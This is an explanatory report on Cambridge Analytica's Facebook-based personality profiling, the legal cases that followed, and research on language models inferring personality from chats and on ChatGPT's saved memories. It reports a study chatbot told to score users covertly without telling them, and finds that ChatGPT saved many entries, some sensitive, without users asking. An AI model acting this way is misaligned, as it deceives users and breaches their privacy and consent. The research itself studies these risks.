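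The quiz-takers' consent would have been inadequate even if the promise had been true, because they did not specifically agree to voter profiling or political advertising. The request on the screen said that the researchers were interested in "demographics and likes" and mentioned neither use. People who answer a paid survey may be content for a researcher to study their Likes without agreeing to let a political consultancy store a personality score beside their home address.

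Leaving the default sharing setting on Facebook's apps page unchanged is poor evidence that the quiz-takers' friends consented. When the FTC announced its action against Facebook, it alleged that many users did not know about the sharing and so took no steps to stop it. Nor could the quiz-takers consent for their friends. They could decide what to do with their own Likes, but they had no authority over their friends' Likes and could not have known what those would reveal.

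Facebook's 2014 rule change dealt with only part of this problem. It was meant to stop apps from collecting friends' data, although the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that dozens of developers kept their access under private arrangements, some until June 2018. But the quiz-takers' answers could also be used, as in the beauty campaign, to profile people who had never taken a test, no matter how a company obtained their Likes.

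David Carroll, an American professor who wanted to see his own profile, asked SCL Elections for his data under British law. The ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* records an enforcement notice requiring the company to deal properly with his request. SCL Elections did not comply, and was prosecuted and fined £18,000.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

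The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to delete, within ten days, the data collected through the app and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from it even in part. The company could keep material that an authority or court needed. The order also banned it from using, selling or benefiting from the data or anything derived from it. Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had already agreed to destroy such data and related work product in settlements that the FTC announced in July.

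If the company had deleted only the Likes, it would have kept most of what it had paid for. A formula like the one in Kosinski and colleagues' study consists of weights and contains no names, so it could still score new people after the company had erased every original profile. The scores in the voter records would also remain, as would any later models SCL had trained on them. The words "in part" matter because SCL had merged GSR's data into a larger database.

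The remedy came late, however. In December 2015, after press reports about the data, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the companies delete it. Nix certified in April 2017 that SCL had done so. The ICO established from internal emails and interviews that staff had searched for the data in early 2016 and deleted more around the time of the certificate, but were confused about how well the deletion had worked. Investigators also found data in private Gmail accounts, and evidence that Kogan or GSR had shared some with the University of Toronto and a company called Eunoia Technologies. Phillips found that people or organisations still had the data or models based on it. An order against a bankrupt company cannot retrieve every copy, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether someone else's model had been trained on one.

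### The cases against Facebook

Facebook settled the government's case for $5 billion and accepted a stricter version of its 2012 privacy order. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020 and called the alleged conduct "stunning", according to MediaPost's *Facebook's $5 Billion Settlement With FTC Over 'Stunning' Privacy Violations Granted Approval*. The FTC (2020) then adopted the new order by three votes to two. The dissenting commissioners thought it too weak to fix the problems or deter new violations.

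Under the 2020 order, Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, supervise outside apps more closely, and report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users. It must not misrepresent how private users' information is. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) summarises these duties and describes an attempt since 2023 to tighten them, partly because the FTC believed that the company, now called Meta, lacked an effective privacy programme. Meta disputes this and, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, argues that only the federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement. None of the duties forbids Facebook to infer users' traits for its own advertising. A 2025 complaint about advertising based on Meta AI conversations invokes the order.

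Facebook also paid the ICO £500,000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2019) alleged that Facebook knew of the sale to Cambridge Analytica by December 2015 but told investors until March 2018 that such misuse was a hypothetical risk. According to Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, Facebook settled that case for $100 million. Kint also found that a child-safety settlement of August 2026 included about $459 million for 46 states and two territories, to end their claims over Cambridge Analytica.

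New Mexico went to trial instead. In September, the jury found more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law and agreed with the state that Facebook had made deceptive statements about protecting users' data (Schuettler, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026). Facebook's lawyers had called the evidence outdated and said that in five years the state had found only one other data breach. In October, the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

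### Were the scores accurate?

SCL's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Documents from September 2015 list about 500 consumer data points on each of 160 million people, and psychological inventories with 10 data points on each of 30 million. Most of SCL's data science relied on free, widely used software libraries, and the ICO found no proprietary technology in it. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In emails, staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their leaders were telling the public.

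The use of ordinary methods does not show that the scores were useless, since Kosinski and colleagues had also used standard techniques. No published test compares Kogan's scores for the friends with questionnaire answers, but the average correlations that Azucar and colleagues found across many studies give a rough guide. Scores with that accuracy would put between 59% and 63% of people in the correct half of each scale. If errors on the five traits are independent, only about 9% of people would be in the correct half on all five, compared with 3% from random guessing. Such scores may help a campaign choose a large audience, but they describe individual voters poorly.

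Kogan told a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that it made little sense to use his data to target advertisements on Facebook, because Facebook's own tools did this better. He had an interest in playing down the affair, and SCL had an interest in overstating its abilities to customers.

### Did the targeting change votes?

Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the Observer in March 2018 that the company had built models from millions of Facebook profiles to target people's "inner demons". The company replied that it had used none of GSR's data in its work for the Trump campaign. The ICO could not settle this dispute. It understood that at least part of the data had been used in political campaigns, and suspected that these included campaigns in the 2016 presidential election, but could not trace particular data to a particular campaign. It also found signs that similar models,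 based partly on predicted personality, had been applied to data from the Republican National Committee.

The evidence on the Brexit referendum is clearer. The ICO concluded that GSR's data could not have played a part, because the data Kogan shared with SCL related to American voters. SCL had considered targeting British voters in the same way in 2014 but apparently did not go ahead. Some coverage, such as the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), treated this finding as clearing the company in general. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and did not clear the company of all wrongdoing. The objection is sound, since the letter also describes poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the company had stayed in business.

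Even proof that a campaign used the scores would not show that they changed votes. Showing that would require randomly assigning voters to see either trait-matched or ordinary advertisements and comparing the two groups, which neither the FTC nor the ICO attempted. Some researchers doubt that the effect was large. Eckles and colleagues questioned whether even the Facebook experiments had isolated the effect of matching, and studies of political microtargeting have had mixed results. In the beauty campaign, matched wording was associated with 5.3 more purchases per 100,000 women reached, equivalent to about 1,600 more purchases among 30 million people. This indicates only a rough scale, because buying cosmetics is very different from voting and campaigns show their advertisements repeatedly. A small effect could still matter in a close election, but there is no direct evidence that Cambridge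 Analytica's personality scores affected how people voted.

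## Inferring personality from chatbot conversations

To score voters' personalities, Cambridge Analytica needed their Likes and a quiz that linked Likes to personality. A company that runs a chatbot already holds long records of what its users write, and a language model can turn these into personality scores. Researchers first tried this on social media posts. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave people's Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. The models' scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, close to the average that Marengo and Montag found for methods based on social media data. Later studies of conversations found correlations from about zero to above 0.5, and much of the difference seems to depend on what people talk about.

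### Two ways to score a conversation

The simpler method is to give a language model the conversation and ask for the scores. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) used GPT-4 this way. The software sent GPT-4 a transcript of each conversation, with the user's messages marked, and asked it to rate the user from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The instructions told GPT-4 to consider both what the user shared and how they responded, and to return only whole numbers. The software repeated this three times for each conversation and averaged the results. If GPT-4 rated Nora's extraversion at 2, 3 and 3, her score would be 2.67. This method requires no questionnaire data because it relies on associations between language and personality that the model learned in its general training.

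The other method, fine-tuning, trains an existing model further on examples of one task. Researchers collect chats from people who have also completed a personality questionnaire, and divide these people into, for instance, low, medium and high scorers on extraversion. They feed the chats to a text classifier such as RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model from Meta. The classifier converts each chat into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for each class. At first it might give one of Nora's chats a probability of 0.3 for "low". Her questionnaire puts her in the low class, so training changes the model's weights slightly to raise this probability. After many such corrections, the researchers test the classifier on people whose chats were not used in training. If they tested it on other chats by the same people, it could succeed by recognising Nora's job or hobbies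 instead of signs of introversion.

RoBERTa-base can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) therefore cut long transcripts into segments of that length, converted each segment into numbers and averaged the numbers across segments. They point out that averaging may blur a signal that appears in only one place, such as Nora's message about the party.

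Fine-tuning takes more work, but it uses real examples to connect people's wording with their questionnaire answers. A chatbot company would need questionnaire results from only a sample of its users and could then score everyone else.

### Covert assessment by a chatbot

In February 2024, Peters, Cerf and Matz recruited Americans online, 566 of whom completed the study. Participants knew they would talk to an AI system, but the researchers told them nothing about the purpose. Each participant sent 15 messages and then filled in the 60-statement questionnaire by Soto and John.

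The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their hidden instructions. The first was instructed to get to know the user, rate their Big Five traits and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". The second was instructed to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time. The third was given the common default instruction to be a helpful assistant. Within each version, half the participants were asked to chat as they would with a new acquaintance, and the other half to use the chatbot as they normally would. Which of these instructions participants received made no significant difference to accuracy.

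| Chatbot's role | Average correlation, all five traits | Extraversion, users asked to chat | Extraversion, users free to do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert assessment | 0.443 | 0.590 | 0.496 |
| Getting acquainted | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.114 |
| Plain assistant | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.087 |

GPT-4 scored all the transcripts with the same instruction, so the differences come from the conversations. The covert version asked questions that led people to reveal more about their personality. The plain assistant asked few questions, and neither of its correlations for extraversion was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only about 94 people in each group, the true correlations could still be as high as 0.3. For agreeableness, the plain assistant's correlations were about 0.2 and significantly above zero, so even these short, ordinary exchanges revealed something about that trait.

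Covert assessment did not make the conversation noticeably worse. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how natural it was at 5.2 and 5.1 in the two covert groups, 5.6 and 5.3 in the two acquaintance groups, and 4.6 in both assistant groups. Across six such questions, Peters and colleagues found no systematic pattern of significant differences between the covert and acquaintance versions. Participants preferred both to the plain assistant, except on answer quality. Users therefore can't count on noticing when a chatbot is assessing them. Peters and colleagues recommend that chatbots disclose what they infer about people, because a company could collect traits this way and use them for advertising. They did not show participants any offers, so the experiment doesn't measure whether offers based on the scores would have influenced anyone.

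The inferred scores were also too low, with GPT-4 rating people's extraversion on average about 1.2 points below their own rating on the five-point scale. This error does not affect the correlation, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. But if a company labelled everyone below 3 an introvert, people who rate themselves at 4 could easily be given that label. The gap was 1.3 points for participants aged 37 and over and 1.1 for younger ones, so a fixed cutoff would mislabel more of the older group. A company can avoid most of this problem by selecting the users with the lowest scores instead of using a fixed cutoff.

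### What the correlations mean for one person and for a campaign

Suppose a system ranks users by inferred extraversion and flags the lowest third as introverts. Call a person an introvert if their questionnaire score is in the lowest third too. If the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve, then

share of flagged people who are introverts = P(X < c and Y < c) / (1/3)

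where X is the questionnaire score, Y is the inferred score, and c is the cutoff for the lowest third, 0.43 standard deviations below average. The correlation r determines how often both scores fall below the cutoff. The table uses 0.12 and 0.44, the rounded averages for the plain assistant and the covert version.

| Correlation | Flagged people in the lowest third (introverts) | In the middle third | In the highest third |
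|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.12 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.44 | 52% | 32% | 16% |

If the plain assistant's scores put Nora in the flagged group, she is still probably not an introvert. Almost three in ten people in that group are in the most extraverted third of the population. With the covert version, the label is right about half the time and the opposite of the truth for about one person in six.

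A campaign works with averages across many users. Suppose the system flags 1 million of 3 million users as introverts, meaning the least extraverted third. If it chose at random, about 333,000 of them would be introverts. With the plain assistant's correlation of 0.12 the number rises to about 380,000, and with the covert version's 0.44 to about 520,000. The flagged group is on average 1.09 × r standard deviations less extraverted than all users, because the average of the lowest third of a bell curve lies 1.09 standard deviations below its middle. This gives 0.13 for the plain assistant and 0.48 for the covert version. The audience that Matz and colleagues reached through introverted Likes was 0.20 below average, and the beauty retailer sold more to it with matched advertisements. A correlation of 0.18 would be enough to assemble an audience that introverted, and the chatbot that only got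 acquainted with people averaged 0.19 for extraversion across its two groups. Scores that are a poor guide to Nora's own personality could therefore still be useful to an advertiser, if the retailer's extra sales really came from matching the wording to personality.

### Real ChatGPT histories

People may reveal less when they chat at a researcher's request than when they need help. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) therefore uses real ChatGPT logs, with 62,090 chats from 668 people. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to sort people into three classes on each trait. The classifiers did better than random in "multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. Nora's question about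 avoiding a birthday party is a chat of this kind.

The 44% is a relative gain, so the accuracy it implies depends on the baseline, which is the accuracy a program reaches without using the chats. If the three classes are equally large, guessing is right 33% of the time, and a gain of 44% gives 33.3 × 1.44 = 48%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, slightly better than the average for covert assessment. If the classes are uneven, the baseline can be higher, because a program can do better than 33% by naming the largest class every time.

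A press report on the study, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), gives an accuracy of up to 61%. If this is the highest figure for any trait and topic, the baseline for the extraversion result was at most about 42%, because 42 × 1.44 is 60.5. The accuracy for extraversion in these chats would then be between 48% and 61%. When researchers single out one result from many combinations of traits and topics, it also tends to look better than it would with new people.

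The reports also disagree about which traits are easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the low end of neuroticism, so they disagree only about agreeableness and extraversion. One possible reason is that raw accuracy and improvement over the baseline can rank traits differently. If 55% of people fall into the middle class for a trait, a classifier with 61% accuracy improves on the baseline by only 11%. On a trait with three equal classes, 48% accuracy is a 44% improvement. The improvement is the better measure of lost privacy because it shows what the chats revealed beyond what anyone could guess from how common each class is.

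According to both reports, longer histories gave better predictions, and a chatbot that stores memories can draw on more than one conversation. Desmarais writes that the researchers consider the risk to individuals quite small but see major risks at large scale, such as propaganda campaigns. The arithmetic above supports this view as long as nobody uses the scores to make decisions about individuals. According to RBC-Ukraine, the researchers propose a filter that removes excess personal information before a message leaves the user's device. Such a filter could delete the colleague's name from Nora's message but could hardly delete her wish to avoid the party, because the chatbot needs that to answer her.

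### Weak results from real interviews

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) at Kent State University obtained much poorer results from people talking about their own lives. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* used interviews with 518 adults, including firefighters, students and people recovering from injuries. The participants spoke about the previous day and about stressful or happy events, averaging almost 3,000 words each. Four language models then estimated their answers to a ten-statement questionnaire and their Big Five scores. No correlation between the estimates and the actual answers or scores was higher than 0.27.

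The scores were nevertheless very stable. When GPT-4.1 mini scored the same 50 people three times, agreement between its extraversion scores was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. Its answers to the statement "is outgoing, sociable" were also stable, at 0.93, yet every model's answers to this statement correlated negatively with what people said about themselves. A company that checked its system only by running it twice would miss this error. The models also placed far too many people in the high group for agreeableness and conscientiousness, whereas GPT-4's scores in the experiment by Peters and colleagues were too low. A correction that works for one kind of conversation may therefore make scores less accurate for another.

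In the larger set of interviews, asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve accuracy, although Zhu and Coifman (2025) had found that GPT-4o became more accurate when it first estimated individual questionnaire answers and then used them to calculate the traits. An earlier version of the same work, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), compared the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 and the whole transcript. Correlations were below 0.06 for most traits with 100 words, and were higher with 1,000 words than with the full transcript.

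In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on these interviews. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same settings. For RoBERTa-base, the table gives the range of results across three settings.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted | RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
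| Openness | −0.03 | 0.25 to 0.26 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting for most traits, but its results for extraversion are unreliable. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.17 just from retraining the model. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model on only a fifth of the participants, about 104 people.

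The high figures for conscientiousness and agreeableness also need caution. The interviews came from five studies with different questions, and the firefighters, for example, talked about firefighting. If firefighters and students differ in their average scores, a model can predict conscientiousness fairly well by recognising who is a firefighter. The study does not rule this out, and Zhu and colleagues warn that results from the combined group may not hold equally for any one population. The model could then be much less accurate for a shop whose customers are all students.

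The ten-statement questionnaire may also explain some of the low correlations. It measures each trait with two statements, and people's answers to the two openness statements agreed poorly. A model cannot closely match such imprecise scores. The questionnaire can't explain all of the low correlations, though, since the fine-tuned model reached 0.72 for conscientiousness with the same questionnaire.

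### Yes-or-no labels

Many studies of personality in text use yes-or-no labels instead of scores. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small models whether each trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Only about 20% of the 14,221 Reddit posts were labelled "extraverted", so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 80% accurate without identifying any extraverted posts.

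To detect such programs, the researchers calculated a measure called F1 separately for "yes" and "no". It combines the share of texts given a label that were labelled correctly with the share of texts that should have received the label and did. When the two labels are equally common, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5 for each. Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, trait, instruction and type of text reached 0.5 for both labels. Most of the 13 involved openness or agreeableness, and extraversion was among the hardest traits to infer.

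These tests posed difficulties that a company could avoid. Half of the Reddit posts had 25 words or fewer, and the simple instruction given to the small models was to judge the text, not the person who wrote it. GPT-4 also gave no valid answer for about 5% of the Reddit posts, apparently because of its safety filters.

### Guided conversations and personal narratives

Other recent studies report more favourable results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial language models people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by other people usually do, and averaging the seven models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which suggests that they reflect more than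 how a person fills in questionnaires. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the models can judge someone's personality as well as, or better than, the people closest to them. As with Likes, accuracy here is measured against the person's own description of themselves.

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chatbot had a prepared question for each conversation, and a second model scored all 20 transcripts together. Its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-statement questionnaire, with extraversion the highest. With so few people, the true correlation for extraversion could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.77. In one conversation, the chatbot asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day,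 which is close to asking directly about extraversion. Participants rated the chatbot's profile as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5.

*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* supports the idea that the content of answers matters. Its job-interview chatbot needed detailed answers relevant to each trait, and short answers without context limited its accuracy. This fits the difference between the covert interviewer and the plain assistant in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the long Kent State interviews worked so poorly with prompting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people express more personality in unconstrained accounts than in answers to set questions. The questionnaire's precision may also matter. According to *From direct scoring to cue integration*, such results depend partly on the source text, the measure used for comparison and the visibility of the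 trait. A company therefore could not assume that a figure from one study applies to its own chats.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest models they name are GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 release on research at Mainz University, reports that chatbots can identify individual traits in texts, but the seven models studied were no newer than these. Stronger models may well detect subtler signs. But on the Kent State interviews, GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini when both worked from instructions alone, and no model can detect introversion from a chat that contains no signs of it.

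### Hiding one's personality from a chatbot

*How to Trick AI* (Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues, 2020), which predates the current chatbots, tested whether people could protect themselves from having their personality inferred. The study used Juji, a commercial chatbot that infers personality from text and was used mainly for customer service and job interviews. Juji's makers had developed its method with tweets from 15 million Twitter users. The method relied on features such as word counts, text length and keywords, and needed about 1,000 words from a person.

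Participants first spent about 45 minutes with the chatbot, solving a smartphone problem, booking a holiday and buying a backpack. It asked about the product but also asked more personal questions, such as what their ideal holiday would be. Participants then saw their personality profiles and repeated the three tasks, this time trying to mislead the chatbot. They had to keep the same goals, since a person who needs a backpack can't hide their personality by asking for something else. The researchers offered €50 to the participant whose two profiles differed most.

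In interviews, participants came up with 41 strategies for disguising their personality, but managed to use only some of them while chatting. They shifted their scores on all five traits by nearly 10%. Everyone chatted naturally first and used the strategies second, so part of this shift may be ordinary variation between two conversations. Participants found the effort too exhausting for everyday use.

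It isn't known whether the same strategies would work against a language model, which can use the meaning of a whole message. The study's conditions were also unusually good for hiding personality, because participants knew the chatbot was assessing them, had already seen a profile, and could win money. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, people had no reason to disguise anything because they didn't know the chatbot was rating them.

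Participants in the 2020 study regarded personality as very sensitive data, but people are sometimes willing to share it. Völkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of 256 people in which more than 60% were willing to share a computed personality profile at work. Those people worried that others might misread the profile and wanted to be able to control and change it.

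## What ChatGPT's memory records about users and which uses they accept

Researchers can score chat logs to learn what a company could infer about users, but this doesn't show what the company keeps. ChatGPT's memory partly shows what one company keeps, because it includes short written notes that users can download and share with researchers. Most of these notes describe users' goals, preferences and circumstances. They are not personality scores, but a language model can derive statements about personality from them. How people feel about this depends largely on who uses the result.

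### How a message becomes a memory

During a conversation, ChatGPT can use a tool named "bio" to save a note about the user, such as "User declined a colleague's birthday party". In later conversations, ChatGPT can add saved notes to the text the model processes before it answers. Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that a detail from a question about dinner can therefore resurface when the same person asks about work or money.

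OpenAI launched these saved memories in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process added in April 2025 goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful, without a cue such as "remember". A more capable version, released in June 2026, updates its notes as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one, and gives users a summary they can correct.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations is close to Nora's case. A user plans a trip to Singapore, and their earlier chats indicate that they prefer a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. With memory on, ChatGPT plans for "good but not overly social dining" and puts restaurants that take reservations ahead of busy food halls. These suggestions would suit many introverts, but nothing in the example indicates that ChatGPT has estimated the user's extraversion.

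### From notes to conclusions

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system, the General User Model (GUM), that draws explicit conclusions about users from records of their activity. Its input can be screenshots, emails, chats or anything else a language model can process. For each new record, the model writes out its reasoning and then a proposition about the user, such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". It rates its confidence in the proposition from 1 to 10, and how quickly the proposition will go out of date. The system then searches for related earlier propositions and rewrites them in light of the new one.

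In the researchers' example, the proposition about recipes had a confidence of 6, as did a second one, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system merged them into a claim about a lasting habit, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and gave it full confidence, a 10. The same procedure could turn Nora's party and her holiday plans into "User prefers to be alone".

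Shaikh and colleagues tested GUM on the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged 76% of its propositions accurate, including every one with a confidence of 10. To check the confidence ratings as a whole, the researchers calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in a proposition, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the person called it accurate and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and GUM's was 0.17. Giving every proposition the same confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, so GUM's ratings were hardly better overall. The main reason is that GUM was often right when its confidence was low. An advertiser could avoid this problem by using only the propositions with the highest confidence.

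Some of GUM's propositions would be useful for selling things. One participant occasionally ordered food deliveries, and GUM concluded from this that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. Another said of GUM's blunt conclusions that "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing". GUM also attributed interests to someone because of a phishing email they had received. Shaikh and colleagues warn that advertisements and spam could rewrite a person's profile in this way.

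Monteiro and colleagues adapted GUM to ChatGPT histories in the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people the inferences made about them. In their sick-leave example, a woman asks for help with a note to her manager, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and offers to send a client some work that night. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracts these three facts and links each to its message. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then combines them into inferences, including one, with 78% confidence, that she may feel responsible for keeping work going while she is ill. This resembles a statement about conscientiousness, although she only wanted help with wording. The tool also gives the inference a sensitivity score of 84%, an estimate of how private, unexpected or potentially harmful it is.

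The tool used at most 100 recent conversations per person and four messages from each. It produced 411 inferences from an average of 208 messages. ChatGPT itself may infer less, more or something different, and Monteiro and colleagues stress that their tool cannot show what a commercial system infers or keeps.

### Eighty donated histories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines real notes that ChatGPT saved about its users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, used this right to request their histories, then donated them for research. Data donation doesn't depend on the company agreeing to work with researchers, but it reveals only what the company includes in the copy.

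The researchers searched the histories for the phrase that the bio tool records when it updates a memory. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 donors. In conversations with at least one entry, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

| Finding | Share of the 2,050 entries | Method |
|---|---|---|
| User had not asked for the entry | 96% | Search of users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" |
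| Contains personal data | 28% | Labels by GPT-4o, based on the GDPR's definition |
| Contains special-category data | 7% | Labels by GPT-4o, based on the GDPR's definition |
| Contains psychological content | 52% | Labels by GPT-4o, using seven kinds of mental state |
| Grounded in what the user wrote | 84% | Overlap between the words of the entry and the user's history |

The word search could miss an unusually phrased request, but other data also indicate that requests are rare. Garimella analysed 12,112 entries from 766 users and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. That analysis was a first pass that took a few hours. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and the labels were spot-checked rather than systematically checked by people. ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates one of these notes, according to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*, so a note saved without a request is not necessarily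 saved in secret.

Of the entries with "psychological content", 73% contained a desire, a broad category that includes preferences and goals, and 14% contained an emotion. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mainly stores lasting goals and plans, whereas advertising platforms can manage with broad traits and interests. A list of someone's goals may still reveal their traits, and a few entries record weaknesses directly. One donor's memory contained the note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times", which an advertiser could use to reach lonely people without a personality model.

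The 84% offers limited reassurance because it is the average share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memory entries. Comparing entries only with the message that triggered them lowers the figure to 47%. Shared words also don't make an entry true. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated the content of 77% of entries, in the same or other words. It rated 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of the weak ratings arose because it could not see files that users had uploaded. ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana." It therefore draws some conclusions about users when it saves entries, before any system like GUM processes them.

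The figures for personal and special-category data are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English-language entries by hand, and agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. If GPT-4o's shares of 28% and 7% were right, answering "no" for every entry would match the human labels more often, about 82% of the time on average. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably covers every entry in someone's account, so the 28% is better understood as the share of entries that themselves contain identifying details, such as a name or an occupation. The labels for psychological content are more dependable, with 93% agreement between people and GPT-4o.

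The donors were few and nearly all from the United States and Europe. They were also willing to hand over their chats, so people with more to hide are probably underrepresented. All the entries come from the saved-memories tool, so they don't cover what ChatGPT compiles in the background, which has been the core of the system since June 2026.

### Sensitive memories and OpenAI's policy

When OpenAI introduced memory, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. Of the 65 donors with memory entries, 35% had health information in them and 54% had special-category data, the kinds of data that European law gives extra protection. These include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not personality.

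Dash and colleagues do not report how many of these sensitive entries users had requested. However, about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, and users requested only 84 entries of any kind. If both counts are right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 sensitive entries without a request. This conflicts with OpenAI's stated aim, but it does not prove that the company wanted the data, because training a model to avoid something often only partly works.

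Garimella used a narrower definition of highly sensitive content and found it in 84 entries (0.7%) from 46 users. Some contained the names and doses of psychiatric drugs, and one contained a database password. About 65% of entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as partners, children and coworkers. Nora's colleague could be one of them. Like the Facebook friends in the Cambridge Analytica case, these people did not consent to the collection of their information. They also have no way to find out that the entries exist.

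OpenAI's help pages from autumn 2026 don't fully match. *Your year with ChatGPT* says the model's training discourages it from saving health details unless asked. *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and advises them to check their settings. These statements are compatible, but the warning leaves users to catch the failures. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but 4% of the entries that Dash and colleagues found fit that definition.

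### Contextual integrity

The same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, so a list of sensitive topics cannot settle whether a use of someone's data is acceptable. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about a depression in confidence, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would break the norms about who receives the information and on what terms.

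Nora told ChatGPT about the party to get help with a reply. Using the note to improve a later message to the same colleague fits that purpose. Using it to plan a quiet holiday may also fit, if she sees the chatbot as a general assistant. If an advertiser uses it to choose words that will persuade her, both the recipient and the purpose have changed.

GUM includes a filter based on this theory. Before GUM stores a record, a language model identifies what information the record discloses, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then compares this with what the user has shared before. If a professor discusses money only with his spouse, the filter should block a screenshot of his banking password. In the email test, participants still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy preferences. One person had not expected to see friends mentioned by name.

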